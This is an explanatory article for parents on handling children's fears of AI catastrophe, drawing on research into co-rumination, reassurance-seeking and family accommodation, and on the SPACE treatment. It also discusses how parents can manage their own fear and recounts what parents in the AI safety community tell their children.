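A parent can tell the truth, listen carefully and still leave a child more anxious. An August 2026 column in ParentMap, which answers the parent of a 12-year-old girl afraid of climate change and AI, describes this happening in another family. A 12-year-old boy came home shaken by a lesson on ocean warming. He and his mother talked for an hour, looked things up and got sad together. She told the columnist that it was one of the best conversations they had ever had, but that it started their worst three months. The talks turned into what she called a "bad habit" of obsessing about the future.

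The column is signed only "Dr. Laura", who is apparently Laura Kastner. ParentMap's *Laura Kastner, Ph.D* describes her as a clinical professor of psychiatry and behavioural sciences at the University of Washington and co-author of several parenting books. She treats children, adolescents and families, according to Behavioral Tech's *Laura Kastner, PhD*. She has probably met many frightened children, but clinicians mostly see the families for whom such talks went badly. The boy and his mother were also prone to anxiety, so he might have had a bad three months whatever his mother said that afternoon. The columnist blames how they talked rather than the subject, and research partly supports her.

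### Going over it together

The columnist's explanation is co-rumination, which the psychologist Amanda Rose described in her 2002 research on friends. *A Measurement and Prospective Study of Co-Rumination in Parent-Adolescent Conversations* (Abel, 2021) lists four parts: repeating the details, speculating about causes and consequences, encouraging each other to keep talking, and dwelling on how bad the problem feels.

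Rose measured co-rumination with a questionnaire in which people rate 27 statements about how they talk with their closest friend of the same sex, from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("really true"). One statement, quoted in *Problem Talk in Adolescence* (Bastin, Mezulis and colleagues, 2021), is that the friends "try to figure out every one of the bad things that might happen". Two teenagers would find it hard to discuss AI catastrophe without doing some of this.

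The more friends co-ruminate, or go over problems together repeatedly, the closer they tend to feel, but the more anxious and depressed they tend to be. Confiding in someone usually brings people closer, which gives friends a reason to keep co-ruminating. But the repetition can make a problem seem bigger and harder to solve, and each friend may take on the other's distress.

The four parts may not be equally harmful. Abel describes a 2014 study in which Rose and her colleagues observed friends talking instead of using questionnaires. Only dwelling on bad feelings was independently linked to anxiety and depression, while the other three parts were linked to better friendships. If the same is true of families, a short conversation about how hopeless everything feels may be worse than a long one full of questions about AI, which may do no harm.

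*Adjustment trade-offs of co-rumination in mother-adolescent relationships* (Waller and Rose, 2010) surveyed 516 pupils in the fifth, eighth and eleventh grades, roughly ages 10 to 17, and 200 of their mothers. The pupils were asked how they talked and got on with their mothers and how anxious or depressed they felt. Those who co-ruminated more with their mothers had better relationships with them but more anxiety and depression. They were also more "enmeshed", meaning that the boundaries between mother and child had blurred. Ordinary confiding explained part of the closeness but not the enmeshment.

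The links with anxiety and enmeshment were strongest when the talk was about the mother's own problems. A mother who has followed AI forecasts for years can begin by answering her son's question and end by telling him about her own fear. He may then worry about her as well.

### Does co-rumination cause the anxiety?

Waller and Rose's results can't show whether the talk made the children anxious or anxious children wanted more of it. Studies that followed young people over time have had mixed results. Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007) summarises one in which girls who co-ruminated with friends became more anxious and depressed, while boys only became closer to their friends. But in *Clarifying Co-Rumination*, a study of girls in early adolescence, co-rumination did not, on average, predict later changes in depressive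 symptoms.

A study of identical twins, cited in *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect*, found that differences in co-rumination between twins predicted differences in their anxiety. Identical twins share their genes and usually their home, so those can't easily explain the result. The study doesn't establish whether the co-rumination or the anxiety came first.

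Abel's own study gives some evidence that distress can lead to this kind of talk. She analysed conversations between 200 teenagers and their mothers about a tornado that had struck Alabama about five years earlier. Teenagers with more symptoms of trauma in the months after the tornado dwelt more on bad feelings in these conversations, but only if a heart-rate measure suggested their bodies were poor at regulating stress. Researchers had recruited all these teenagers because of aggressive behaviour, so the result may not hold for other teenagers.

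Co-rumination probably makes some children more anxious, especially those who are already vulnerable. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* notes that its effects vary widely and that some teenagers benefit. This research may apply poorly to parents' talks with children about AI, because most of it concerns talk between friends, often about personal troubles. *The Mediating Role of Early Maladaptive Schemas* cites a study whose findings about co-rumination held for conflicts with other people but not for other kinds of stress.

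### Giving the conversation an end

The columnist suggests giving the conversation "a floor": about twenty minutes of real talk, followed by something that uses the body or hands, such as walking, composting or writing to a member of Congress. The activity doesn't have to match the size of the problem. A 12-year-old who can't fix the ocean can still help clean up a park on Saturday. The columnist also recommends being silly, because it is hard to imagine catastrophes while losing at the word game Bananagrams. She admits she has no data for this.

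She cites no study for the twenty minutes either, but the general idea has some support. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* cites evidence that people's mood worsens during co-rumination, particularly when neither person tries to move on to a distraction or a solution. Abel also describes a study of children with asthma, who had fewer emotional and behavioural problems when their mothers talked about stressful episodes by both acknowledging bad feelings and offering solutions. A parent has no solution to AI catastrophe, but can usually help with a smaller problem, such as a friend who keeps sending frightening videos.

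A conversation needs to end when parent and child are repeating themselves, or when they look up another forecast and feel worse without learning anything. Before stopping, the parent should ask whether the child still wants to know anything. A father could then say, "I'm glad you told me. I think we've said what we know for today, so let's walk the dog. We can talk about it again on Saturday." He should then make time for that talk on Saturday.

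### When the same question keeps coming back

Reassurance-seeking means asking the same worried question repeatedly for relief that soon fades. Suppose a nine-year-old boy asks his father every night whether the machines have taken over. Centre for Clinical Interventions' *Responding to Reassurance-Seeking*, a handout from a health service in Western Australia, describes the cycle that keeps such questions going. In this family it might work as follows:

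1. At bedtime the boy remembers a video about AI and feels afraid.
2. He asks, "Have the machines taken over yet?"
3. His father says no, and that they are safe. Both of them feel better.
4. The relief fades. By the next evening the boy wonders whether something has changed, or whether his father really checked.
5. He asks again, because asking worked last time.

Psychologists call the process behind step 5 negative reinforcement, in which people repeat whatever makes an unpleasant feeling go away. It affects the father too, who keeps answering because it ends his son's distress and lets everyone go to bed. Over time the boy relies more on the answer and becomes less able to bear the fear without it. Anxiety Canada's *Addressing Excessive Reassurance Seeking* compares reassuring such a child to pouring water through a net.

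An honest answer can keep this cycle going just as well as a false one. "We are safe tonight" is a good reply the first time a child asks, but the parent has to repeat it the next night. A parent who avoids false reassurance can still end up reassuring a child every evening for months.

A child who repeats a question isn't always seeking reassurance. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* distinguishes wanting help to cope with distress from wanting to feel more certain of being safe. A boy who asks for a hug wants help with the feeling, and one who asks what superintelligence is wants information. A boy who asks again when he already knows what his father will say probably wants certainty, which his father can't give him. The Australian handout lists other signs of reassurance-seeking, such as getting upset when unable to ask or starting to ask about smaller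 everyday matters too.

Children can also get reassurance from a phone. *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (Karr, 2026) describes people who compulsively check the news to see whether a feared event has happened, or who keep asking a chatbot about the same fear in new ways. Karr, a psychologist who treats obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), warns that chatbots are available all night and go on reassuring people when a skilled therapist would stop. A child who is afraid of AI could easily start asking a chatbot every night whether it plans to take over. Karr suggests that people who feel the urge to check set a timer and wait, starting with five minutes and gradually increasing the time.

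### How families adapt to the fear

Psychologists call the changes a family makes to spare a child anxiety "accommodation." *Family Accommodation and Separation Anxiety* reports that 95% to 100% of parents of children with anxiety disorders make such changes. *Frequency and Correlates of Fathers' Accommodation in Pediatric Anxiety Disorders* found that giving reassurance was among the most common forms for both mothers and fathers.

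The father who answers every night is therefore already accommodating his son's fear. He might also check the news with him, sit on the bed until he falls asleep, put the smart speaker in a cupboard and ask everyone not to mention AI at dinner. Each is kind, and doing one once is unlikely to matter. But if they become routine, the boy may conclude that he got through the night because of them, and never find out that he could have managed without them.

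Some children's demands grow until they affect the whole household. Jennifer Louie of the Child Mind Institute describes a girl so worried about the climate that she insisted her family avoid all long car trips and all food packaged in plastic. A child who fears AI could similarly demand that nobody in the house use a phone. Louie recommends compromises rather than absolute rules.

Accommodation can be hard to tell from a reasonable precaution when a child is afraid of AI. One test is whether the family would do the same thing if the child weren't afraid. Parents who don't own a smart speaker because they value their privacy aren't accommodating a child's fear, nor is a mother who campaigns against superintelligence because she thinks it is dangerous.

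### How SPACE works

SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions) treats a child's anxiety by changing what the parents do. Eli Lebowitz developed it at Yale University. Parents attend about 12 weekly sessions, and the child doesn't have to attend any. The parents learn to make supportive statements, which, like the columnist's script, express both acceptance and confidence. They then follow a detailed plan to reduce their accommodation one habit at a time.

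The table applies the main steps to the boy's question. The wording is again only an illustration.

| Step | What the father might do |
|---|---|
| Make supportive statements | "I can see you're scared about AI. I know you can get through this feeling." |
| List the accommodations | He answers the question every night, checks the news with his son and sits with him until he falls asleep. |
| Choose one to reduce | He decides to answer only once each evening. |
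| Tell the child beforehand | He gives his son a short letter one afternoon: "From tonight I'll answer your question about the machines once. If you ask again, I won't answer, because I know you can cope without it." |
| Keep to the plan | When the boy asks again: "You know what I think. This is hard, and you can do it." |
| Choose another | After a few good weeks, he stops checking the news at bedtime. |

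Telling the child beforehand matters even more with AI than with most fears, because if the father suddenly stopped answering, his son might think the machines really had taken over. The plan covers only the repeated question, so the boy can still ask something new, preferably in the daytime, and get a proper answer.

Children often protest at first. In the Child Mind Institute's *Treating Anxiety in Kids by Working With Parents*, the social worker Qiuyuan Liu says some accuse their parents of not loving them. She suggests that parents start with an easy change and both respond the same way, so the child can't go to one for an answer the other won't give. Anxiety Canada warns that giving in even once teaches a child that persistence works, and advises parents to give plenty of attention in other ways while the child adjusts.

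In the last stage of Anxiety Canada's plan, parents leave the child in doubt. If a child asks whether touching a door handle will make them ill, the parent says that maybe it will and maybe it won't. A parent who fears AI catastrophe could truthfully give the same answer about AI, but a nine-year-old could easily hear it as a warning. It would be safer to try this only with a therapist's guidance.

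### Does SPACE work?

*Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues, 2020) compared SPACE with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the standard talking treatment, in which children learn to understand and manage their anxiety. Researchers randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to 12 sessions of either SPACE (64 children) or CBT (60 children). In the SPACE group, therapists saw only the parents, and in the CBT group they treated only the children.

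About 60% of the children in each group no longer had any anxiety disorder after treatment, according to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020). Symptoms improved significantly in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group. The evaluators did not know which treatment each child had received. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more after SPACE.

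The researchers designed the trial to test whether SPACE was about as good as CBT, not whether it was better, so the gap between 87.5% and 75.5% doesn't show that SPACE is better. The trial had no untreated group, and some of the children might have recovered without treatment. Only 97 of the 124 children completed all the sessions and assessments, and 83% of the children were white. Lebowitz also led this trial of his own treatment. He says in *SPACE* that several other randomised trials support it, though it has had fewer than CBT.

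SPACE may not suit every child equally well. Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment* (2021) and found that children who had initially rated their anxiety as high later reported more improvement with CBT than with SPACE. The result is exploratory and the trial was small, but it is a reason not to treat a very anxious child only through the parents without asking the child. There is also less evidence on SPACE for older teenagers. Yale University's trial for 14- to 17-year-olds, *Parent-Based Treatment for Adolescent Anxiety*, was still recruiting in November 2025.

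The trial provides little evidence about children who fear AI but have no anxiety disorder. Their parents can reasonably try supportive statements, and they lose nothing by doing so.

### What if the fear is reasonable?

A parent who thinks AI may well kill everyone could object that these methods treat a correct belief as a disorder, because nobody would tell a father to answer only once if his son kept asking about a fire in their house.

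The objection is partly right. The paper on OCD and health anxiety assumes that people with severe anxiety are stuck believing something is more dangerous than it is, and that a therapist can help them consider a less threatening explanation. A therapist can't honestly do that with AI catastrophe unless the therapist thinks the danger is exaggerated. A girl who is afraid of dogs can also test her fear by meeting friendly ones, but a child who is afraid of an AI takeover has no similar test, because a night without a takeover doesn't show that one won't happen later.

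SPACE depends less on the fear being wrong. In a supportive statement, parents say that the child is scared and can cope, and both can be true whatever the odds of catastrophe. The plan reduces the nightly ritual without trying to change the boy's opinion of AI. Asking again might help him escape a burning house, but asking about AI for the tenth time that week tells him nothing new and doesn't make him safer, and he loses sleep over it. Even a reasonable fear can have this effect. *How to Help a Child Who Experiences Eco-Anxiety* (Clayton, 2025) says that worry about the environment isn't a clinical diagnosis but can be overwhelming.

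Parents who dislike the subject can also misuse this advice by treating every question as reassurance-seeking and every sad conversation as co-rumination. A child who has asked only once or twice deserves an answer, and one tearful conversation about the future is not co-rumination.

### When to get professional help

Grace Berman of the Child Mind Institute judges climate worry by how much it interferes with a child's life and how long it lasts, and the same test works for AI. A teenager who watches videos about AI every day may be fine, while one who stays up all night watching them needs help. Parents should consider seeing a professional if:

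- intense worry gets in the way of school, friendships, family life, sleeping or eating
- it happens more days than not
- it has continued for at least two weeks
- the child becomes very upset whenever the family breaks one of the rules the child has made about AI

NIH's *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety* (2019) adds that anxious children may be irritable or have headaches and stomach aches, so a parent may notice these symptoms before the child mentions AI. Berman says that children who worry a lot about the climate often have other major worries, and some have an undiagnosed anxiety disorder or OCD. A child who worries about AI may likewise have other fears that are harder to talk about.

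If a child talks about suicide or self-harm, parents should get help at once rather than wait two weeks. They also shouldn't start withholding reassurance on their own. Liu says that when a child is depressed or suicidal, therapists may teach the parents the ideas behind SPACE but put off any changes until the child is safe and stable.

Treatment often works, though CBT and medication don't help enough in up to half of cases. The child psychiatrist Bradley Peterson, commenting on a trial of CBT and the antidepressant fluoxetine in 316 young people with severe anxiety, told Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) that children with anxiety disorders "get better with treatment". Some therapists will know little about AI or think the fear is absurd. Parents who take the danger seriously can say so before the first appointment and ask the therapist to work on the child's sleep or schooling without first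 settling whether AI will kill everyone.

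## How should parents handle their own fear?

Molly Kinder had just left her four-year-old at school in Washington when she read on her phone that AI could cause human extinction. She stopped walking. Kinder, a mother of three, knows more about AI than most parents because she left the Brookings Institution to start an organisation that studies how AI affects jobs. But she told Shammas, the CNN reporter, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

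Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia, thought about climate change for a long time before she had a child, and her mother's view that life is worth repeating helped her decide. She didn't think about superintelligent computers when she had her son three and a half years ago, but Kalaycı reports that fear of them is now always on her mind. Other mothers in his account wonder whether they were right to bring children into the world, and look for support in online forums. He also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans believed that AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence.

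A child of three or four is unlikely to come across forecasts of AI catastrophe on their own, but may well notice that a parent has gone quiet at breakfast. Parents of young children may therefore have to deal with their own fear long before their child asks about AI.

### How fear passes from parent to child

Parents can frighten a child by looking afraid or by describing dangers. *A Longitudinal Study on the Relations Among Fear-Enhancing Parenting, Cognitive Biases* measures both with a questionnaire in which children rate how often each parent does certain things. Two of the items are "This parent shows me that he/she is afraid to do certain things" and "This parent warns me explicitly that I should avoid dangerous situations". A father who looks afraid while reading AI forecasts in front of his daughter is doing something like the first, and if he then tells her what the forecasts predict,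 he is also doing something like the second.

Parents also pass on their genes, so some children of anxious parents would be anxious whoever brought them up. An anxious child can also make parents more anxious. *Cognitive Bias as a Mediator in the Relation Between Fear-Enhancing Parental Behaviors* questioned 258 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 and many of their parents only once, which makes it hard to separate these explanations.

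*Intergenerational Transmission of Anxious Information Processing Biases*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which Burstein and Ginsburg trained parents of 8- to 12-year-olds to act anxious, in words and manner, before one of their child's spelling tests and calm before the other. After each test, the child rated how hard it was and how well they had done. Children thought more negatively about the test when their parent had acted anxious, and the effect seemed stronger with fathers. Genes can't explain the difference, since the same children saw both kinds of behaviour.

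The parents in this experiment were acting, and a gloomy view of one spelling test is much less serious than an anxiety disorder. But a child who learns from a parent's face that AI is terrifying may have little else to judge the danger by.

The same review describes a study by Becker and Ginsburg of children aged 6 to 14 who had to give a speech. Observers watched the mothers beforehand for signs of anxiety, such as lip-biting, fidgeting or worried remarks. Children whose mothers showed more anxiety had a poorer opinion of how they had coped, but they did not feel more distressed or think they had performed worse. The study can't rule out a genetic explanation, but it suggests that a parent's worry may affect what children believe about themselves as well as about the danger. That is a reason for worried parents to tell a child "I know you can cope with this", as the clinicians recommend,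 and to say it convincingly.

### What happens when parents hide it

Many parents would conclude that they should hide their fear. Karnilowicz, Waters and Mendes (2019), in *Not in Front of the Kids*, tested what happens when parents hide their emotions. They first put parents under stress by having them give a speech and answer questions in front of two visibly unimpressed evaluators. Each parent then rejoined their child, who was between 7 and 11. The researchers had randomly assigned 51 of the parents to hide their emotions so well that the child would not know they were "feeling anything at all", and the other 53 to act as they would at home.

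In the part of the experiment the paper covers, each parent and child had six minutes to build a Lego house. The child could see pictures of the house but couldn't touch the bricks, and the parent had to build it from the child's instructions without seeing the pictures. Assistants who didn't know what the parents had been told then rated the recordings.

Parents who hid their feelings were less warm and cheerful, responded less to what their children said, and gave them less help with explaining. Their children were also less warm, cheerful and responsive, and the pairs seemed less at ease together. The researchers had expected these children to show more negative moods too, but they don't mention any such change in their summary of the results, so hiding the stress seems to have made the time together less warm and cheerful rather than upsetting.

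Mothers and fathers differed. Fathers who hid their feelings were less warm and responsive than other fathers, but their children were as warm and responsive as other children. Mothers who hid their feelings seemed as warm as other mothers, but their children were less warm towards them. Perhaps the children noticed something in their mothers that the assistants missed. The study included only 48 fathers, split between two groups, so it would be unwise to give mothers and fathers different advice based on this result.

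Hiding a feeling takes effort, which may explain the results. Karnilowicz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who suppressed an emotion still felt it, showed more physical signs of stress, and had worse memory. In one, people who hid their feelings during an argument with the person they were dating later remembered less of what they had both said and more of how they had felt. A parent who is concentrating on looking calm may likewise miss a clue to what their child has heard about AI.

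A companion paper, *Keep It to Yourself?* (Waters, Karnilowicz and colleagues, 2020), examined whether parents' stress passes to their children physically. It found that hiding emotion affected how parent and child behaved and how closely their bodily responses were linked.

The experiment has limits as a guide to talking about AI. The parents' stress came from a speech that had nothing to do with their children, and they built with Lego together rather than discussing something frightening. The parents were also told to hide every emotion, including pleasure, whereas a parent hiding a fear of AI can still show pleasure. Part of the fall in cheerfulness therefore means only that the parents followed instructions.

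Sara Waters, one of the researchers, draws a stronger conclusion. In *Emotional suppression has negative outcomes on children*, a news release from her university, Weybright says the research shows that it is better to express negative emotions in a healthy way than to suppress them. But the experiment didn't test healthy expression. Parents in the comparison group behaved naturally, and most parents naturally hide some of what they feel. The study is therefore good evidence against keeping a blank face, but only indirect evidence for naming a feeling aloud.

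### What a parent can let a child see

The two sets of experiments suggest that showing fear can spread it to the child and that hiding it can make the parent distant, but both tested something close to an extreme. A parent can avoid both extremes by telling the child what the feeling is, showing it only at a strength the child can bear, and letting the child see what the parent does about it. No study has tested this combination, though each part has some support.

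The reason to name the feeling, Waters says in Dean's *This Healthy Parenting Technique Is Unexpected*, is that children are good at noticing subtle signs that something is wrong, and a parent who acts as if nothing has happened sends "two conflicting messages". A child who can't tell what is wrong may feel guilty, as children often did when their mothers hid an HIV diagnosis. A parent should therefore usually add that it isn't the child's fault.

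It is harder to say how much fear a child can bear. Karnilowicz and colleagues used "responsiveness" to mean paying attention to the other person, showing interest and acknowledging what they said, which suggests a rough test. If a father can still do that, his fear is probably not too strong for his daughter to see. If he can't follow what she is telling him about her day, he should calm down before he says anything about AI. He may still be responsive if he cries a little, but probably not if he talks about extinction for half an hour, even in a calm voice.

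Waters also advises angry parents to tell their children how they will make things better, so the children see that problems can be solved. This advice needs some adapting, because a parent can apologise after a quarrel but can't fix AI. Parents can still show that people get through bad feelings and keep trying without being sure of success, which is what Escalona, writing in the 1960s, thought children needed to see.

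The wording below is another untested illustration.

| What the child notices | What the parent could say |
|---|---|
| A four-year-old finds her mother crying over her phone. | "I read something that made me sad. You didn't do anything wrong. I'm going to wash my face, and then we'll make lunch." |
| A nine-year-old asks why his father has been so grumpy all week. | "I've been worrying about something in the news, and I haven't slept well. It isn't your fault. I'm leaving my phone downstairs tonight so that I can sleep." |
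| A 14-year-old hears her mother say there may be no point in saving for a pension. | "You heard me on a bad day. I do worry about what AI could do, and sometimes it gets on top of me. I rang your aunt and I feel better. I'm still paying into the pension. What did you think when you heard me?" |

The first two answers don't mention AI, because the children asked about their parents' moods. If the boy wants to know what was in the news, his father should tell him. The mother of the 14-year-old has to say more, because her daughter has already heard the frightening part. The last detail, about her pension, has to be true. If she has stopped paying into it, her daughter deserves to know why.

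Some feelings are better shared only with other adults, even when a parent could express them calmly. A mother who wonders whether she should have had children may be thinking of the suffering she wants to spare them, but her son would probably hear that she wishes he didn't exist. If he overhears her, she can tell him that she was frightened for him and has never been sorry to have him.

### Dealing with the fear away from the child

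A parent who has just read something alarming should calm down before going back to the children. A walk round the block may reduce the fear. Karnilowicz and colleagues explain that suppressing an emotion, by contrast, starts when the emotion is already under way and changes what other people see without changing the feeling. When there is no time for a walk, hiding the fear until bedtime is a sensible choice. The Lego experiment suggests that the parent will be poorer company for a few minutes, but that matters much less than panicking in front of a five-year-old. The harm presumably grows if a parent hides the same fear every day. In a diary study that Karnilowicz and colleagues cite, parents reported being less responsive to their children on days when they suppressed their emotions more.

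Deciding when to read the news also helps. Kinder read the posts after she had left her children at school. Had she read them on the way there, her four-year-old might have seen her stop suddenly in the street. Parents can leave news about AI until the children are asleep or at school, although reading it just before their own bedtime may keep them awake. They can also ask what they would do differently if the next article were alarming, and if the answer is nothing, they can leave it until the weekend. A parent who looks for new forecasts every hour could also try the timer suggested for people who check the news compulsively.

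Parents should talk to another adult before they talk to a child, especially if they have never said the fear aloud. The first attempt is likely to be the most emotional, and it carries less risk with a friend than with a child. People in an online forum won't laugh at the fear, but they may be just as frightened. Adults can co-ruminate (dwell on worries together) as easily as teenagers, so it helps to confide in at least one person who rarely thinks about AI.

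Some parents will want to act on their fear. Kinder wants mothers to organise and has proposed a group with a name like "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk". Such a group could give frightened parents company and a purpose, and their children would see adults doing something about a worry. It would also expose the parents to more alarming news. A mother who comes home from every meeting more frightened may be doing useful work, but she will need another way to cope.

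Parents should not come to rely on a child for comfort, which is one of the risks of co-rumination. This can happen gradually, particularly with a thoughtful 13-year-old who follows the subject and is good company. Two warning signs are that the parent starts these conversations more often than the child does, and that the parent feels better afterwards but the child doesn't. If the child offers comfort, the parent can accept it without relying on it: "Thank you, that's kind. I've got grown-ups who help me with this, so you don't have to."

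Parents can judge whether they need professional help by the same test they would use for a child, whether or not the fear is reasonable. A father who lies awake every night over a correct forecast may be too tired to look after his children.

### When parents disagree about what to say

Parents often bring different habits to the subject. The journalist Jake Halpern, in *My Teenage Son Thinks the World Is Falling Apart*, calls the two approaches in his family "Disney versus the Iron Curtain". His essay is about nuclear war, climate change and political turmoil, and doesn't mention AI. He grew up in America in the 1980s believing in happy endings, and reassured his sons as his parents had reassured him. His wife, Kasia, grew up in Warsaw and favours almost complete openness. When the boys were toddlers and asked about death, he stalled, but she told them that she and their father would die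 and that someday they would too, and the boys cried.

Kasia's father died of cancer when she was 10, and no one had told her that he was ill, so she wants her own children to be prepared if something terrible happens. Parents who disagree about what to say may find it useful to tell each other where their instincts come from, because the disagreement may have more to do with one parent's childhood than with AI.

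Halpern changed his mind because of his younger son, Lucian, who is now 15. Lucian told him that nuclear war was a matter of when, not if, and seemed to be daring him to disagree. Halpern couldn't, because he had been coming to the same conclusion, and they would both have recognised any grand reassurance as a lie. He decided he had played down the world's problems partly because he didn't want to admit he was powerless to protect his children. Now he tells them that the world is broken and that they need to fix it.

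Halpern was right to give up the false reassurance, but his new message is a poor model for talking about AI. "The world is coming apart" is as much a forecast as "everything will be fine", and a parent can stop giving false reassurance without exaggerating the danger. The message also makes the child responsible for fixing the world. Lucian objected that adults had broken it, and asked why he should be able to fix it if they couldn't. Halpern could only answer that he might fail but had to try. Some teenagers would find that inspiring, but an anxious one could take it as an order. Clinicians tend to tell children instead that safety is a job for parents.

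Kasia's family offers a better model in some ways. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, when she was 11, her mother and stepfather told the children as much as they could and searched Warsaw for iodine pills, which protect the thyroid gland from radiation. They found two doses and gave them to Kasia and her brother. The parents could act on the danger as well as talk about it, and the children could see that their parents put them first. Parents have no similar protection to offer against an AI catastrophe, so the same frankness might be harder for a child to bear. Even Kasia's family, which prized the truth, sometimes delayed it. When the parents hid underground newspapers in the flat a year or so after the accident, they were vague about them at first and explained later.

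Parents may disagree about how dangerous AI is or about how much to tell a child. They don't need to agree on the danger. If a mother thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% and a father thinks it is 1%, either can tell a nine-year-old, "Some people who make AI are afraid of it. Mum worries about that more than Dad does. We both think you're safe tonight." They should avoid asking the child to judge between them. A father who says that Mum has been reading silly things online, or a mother who says that Dad can't face the truth, makes it hard for the child to talk to either of them about AI.

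A dismissive partner can also make the other parent's fear harder to manage. A mother whose husband rolls his eyes whenever she mentions AI still needs someone to talk to, and she may turn to the child if no one else is in the house. The husband can listen for fifteen minutes even if he still disagrees with her about the risk.

When parents disagree about how much to say, they could start with the shorter true answer, because they can add to it later but can't take back a frightening detail. This rule would tend to favor the more protective parent, so it needs two limits. Neither parent should ask the other to lie, and if a child directly asks one parent for their opinion, that parent should give it in words that suit the child's age.

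Sometimes one parent has already given an answer that the other thinks is false. Suppose a boy tells his mother, "Dad told me it can't happen." She can disagree without calling his father a liar, since he may believe what he said. She can say, "Dad's sure about that. I'm less sure, but I don't think anything is going to happen tonight." Then she should tell the father what she said, so that he isn't surprised if the boy raises it with him. Parents who live apart may find this harder, but a short message before the child changes houses is usually enough.

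## What do parents in the AI safety community tell their children?

Julia Wise wrote "Not a lot" under the heading "What we say to them" in her February 2024 essay, *Raising children on the eve of AI*. The essay is probably the best-known account by a parent in the AI safety community, but only two short paragraphs of it are about what her children know. Other parents in the community write about schooling, careers and whether to have children at all, but seldom mention what they have told their children.

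### A family that says little

Wise usually imagines her children going to college and getting jobs, "but with better phones". She finds the other possibilities harder to picture: AI might kill or incapacitate many people, wars and pandemics might become more common, or everyone might have all they need and perhaps live on as software. She feels a little like a parent in 1750 training a child to be a blacksmith when factories are about to arrive.

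But a parent who gave up on blacksmithing in 1750 would have been too early, and Wise points out that many groups in history have wrongly believed the world was about to end. She doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal life because she expected a strange one. Her compromise is to be "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food all summer while the grasshopper enjoys itself. The family travels more, even when the children miss school, and she tries to give them more hugs and more fun. They lose little by doing this if the forecasts are wrong.

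Wise also quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should "find us doing sensible and human things", such as bathing the children. She thinks the passage undervalues the work of preventing the disaster, and one reader doubted that survivors of the atomic bombings would agree with it. It appealed more to another reader, who didn't expect their own work to make any difference to AI.

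One of Wise's daughters became interested in extinction when she learned about the dinosaurs, and used to look out of the window for asteroids. The family had occasionally talked about the risk from AI, and a bit more about the risk from diseases. Wise said the children didn't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they had just lived through. She thought climate change and the loss of panda habitats worried them more, because they had heard more about those from people outside the family.

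That last observation may no longer hold. Since September 2026, a child can easily hear about AI catastrophe from a classmate, so parents who say little can't assume, as they could when Wise wrote, that their children have heard little.

A father who is presumably Wise, since he tells the same asteroid story, recounts a conversation with his eight-year-old in a forum comment. The child asked whether humans would go extinct in the child's lifetime, and he said definitely not. When the child asked why, he explained that as long as the child was alive, humans weren't extinct yet. The child said this didn't make them feel better.

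The father's answer was true by definition, but "definitely not" sounds like a forecast. It misled the eight-year-old only until they asked why, when they saw at once that the reassurance was empty. A joke can make a frightening subject easier to talk about, but the child still needed a real answer afterwards.

The same comment suggests that the two things young children mind about death are dying themselves and being separated from people they love. The thought that everyone else would die too adds little, and a child might even find some comfort in the whole family dying together. This is plausible, but a parent shouldn't offer it as comfort, because a child who had been picturing robots at school would then be picturing the family's death.

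### Why the children still go to school

A child who hears that AI will change everything may reasonably ask why they have to do homework. Wise's later essay, *Why we're still doing normal school* (2025), contains several honest answers, though it doesn't discuss what to tell children about catastrophe.

Wise finds it "pretty absurd" that schools are in effect preparing her children for 2019. Ideally, they would have a tutor and spend more time outdoors, but she values school because the other children are there. During the pandemic, a first-grade teacher asked the class to draw things they loved, and one of Wise's children drew her classmates as little heads on a screen. Wise and her husband also don't want to give up jobs they value to teach at home, and one of the children dislikes learning activities with her. She says their local public school suits the children, and that she would look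 harder at alternatives if it didn't.

Her reasoning about the future is also simple enough to explain to a teenager. She thinks that in many possible futures, nothing parents do now to prepare their children will matter much, so she plans for the futures where preparation helps. She guesses that people will still want human musicians, and that robots may not be good enough for childcare, nursing or plumbing. If nobody needs to work, she would like her children to be able to carry out projects, get on with other people, handle their emotions, tell reliable information from unreliable, and make things.

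Psychologists who don't start from forecasts of catastrophe give similar advice. Allegheny County ELRC's *Podcast Discusses How Caregivers Can "Future Proof" Their Children* summarises a conversation between Dave Anderson of the Child Mind Institute and Lisa Damour, a psychologist and author. They recommend protecting children's sleep, eating together as a family, and encouraging hobbies, flexible thinking and "emotional durability". Parents who disagree about AI could therefore agree on most things about raising a child, and they don't need a frightening prediction to justify this advice.

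Preparing children for AI has also attracted more attention than talking to them about it. *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025), a New York magazine feature, is about how both AI pessimists ("doomers") and optimists ("bloomers") are preparing their children for the future. It begins with Wise, a mother of three in Boston, whom Wallace credits with raising a question that no bestselling parenting expert had asked.

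### The question nobody answered

Wise's first essay drew dozens of replies on LessWrong, a forum where many members of the AI safety community write. One came from a curator, who chooses posts for the site to feature and whose first child was three months old. The curator said it was an open question how a child can stay mentally well after an honest parent tells them that humanity will probably die out soon. The curator also felt unexpectedly weighed down by a strong desire to give the child a good world and a sense of being unable to ensure it.

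The next reply congratulates the curator and asks about the decision to have a child. Most of the others discuss careers, computers or happiness statistics. The forum's members will argue at length about almost any topic, so they may have said little about what to tell children because they had little to offer.

One parent, who was writing a book for a six-year-old son, said that children should hear about the dangers ahead. This parent tries to behave as if the family already lived in a utopia, but argued that even in a utopia people can tell children scary fairy tales, because "kids love scary stuff". Many children do, but a child who hears about killer AI in a fairy tale may think it is as imaginary as dragons, and may feel tricked on learning that the storyteller believed in it. The parent would have to explain at some point which part of the story worries real people.

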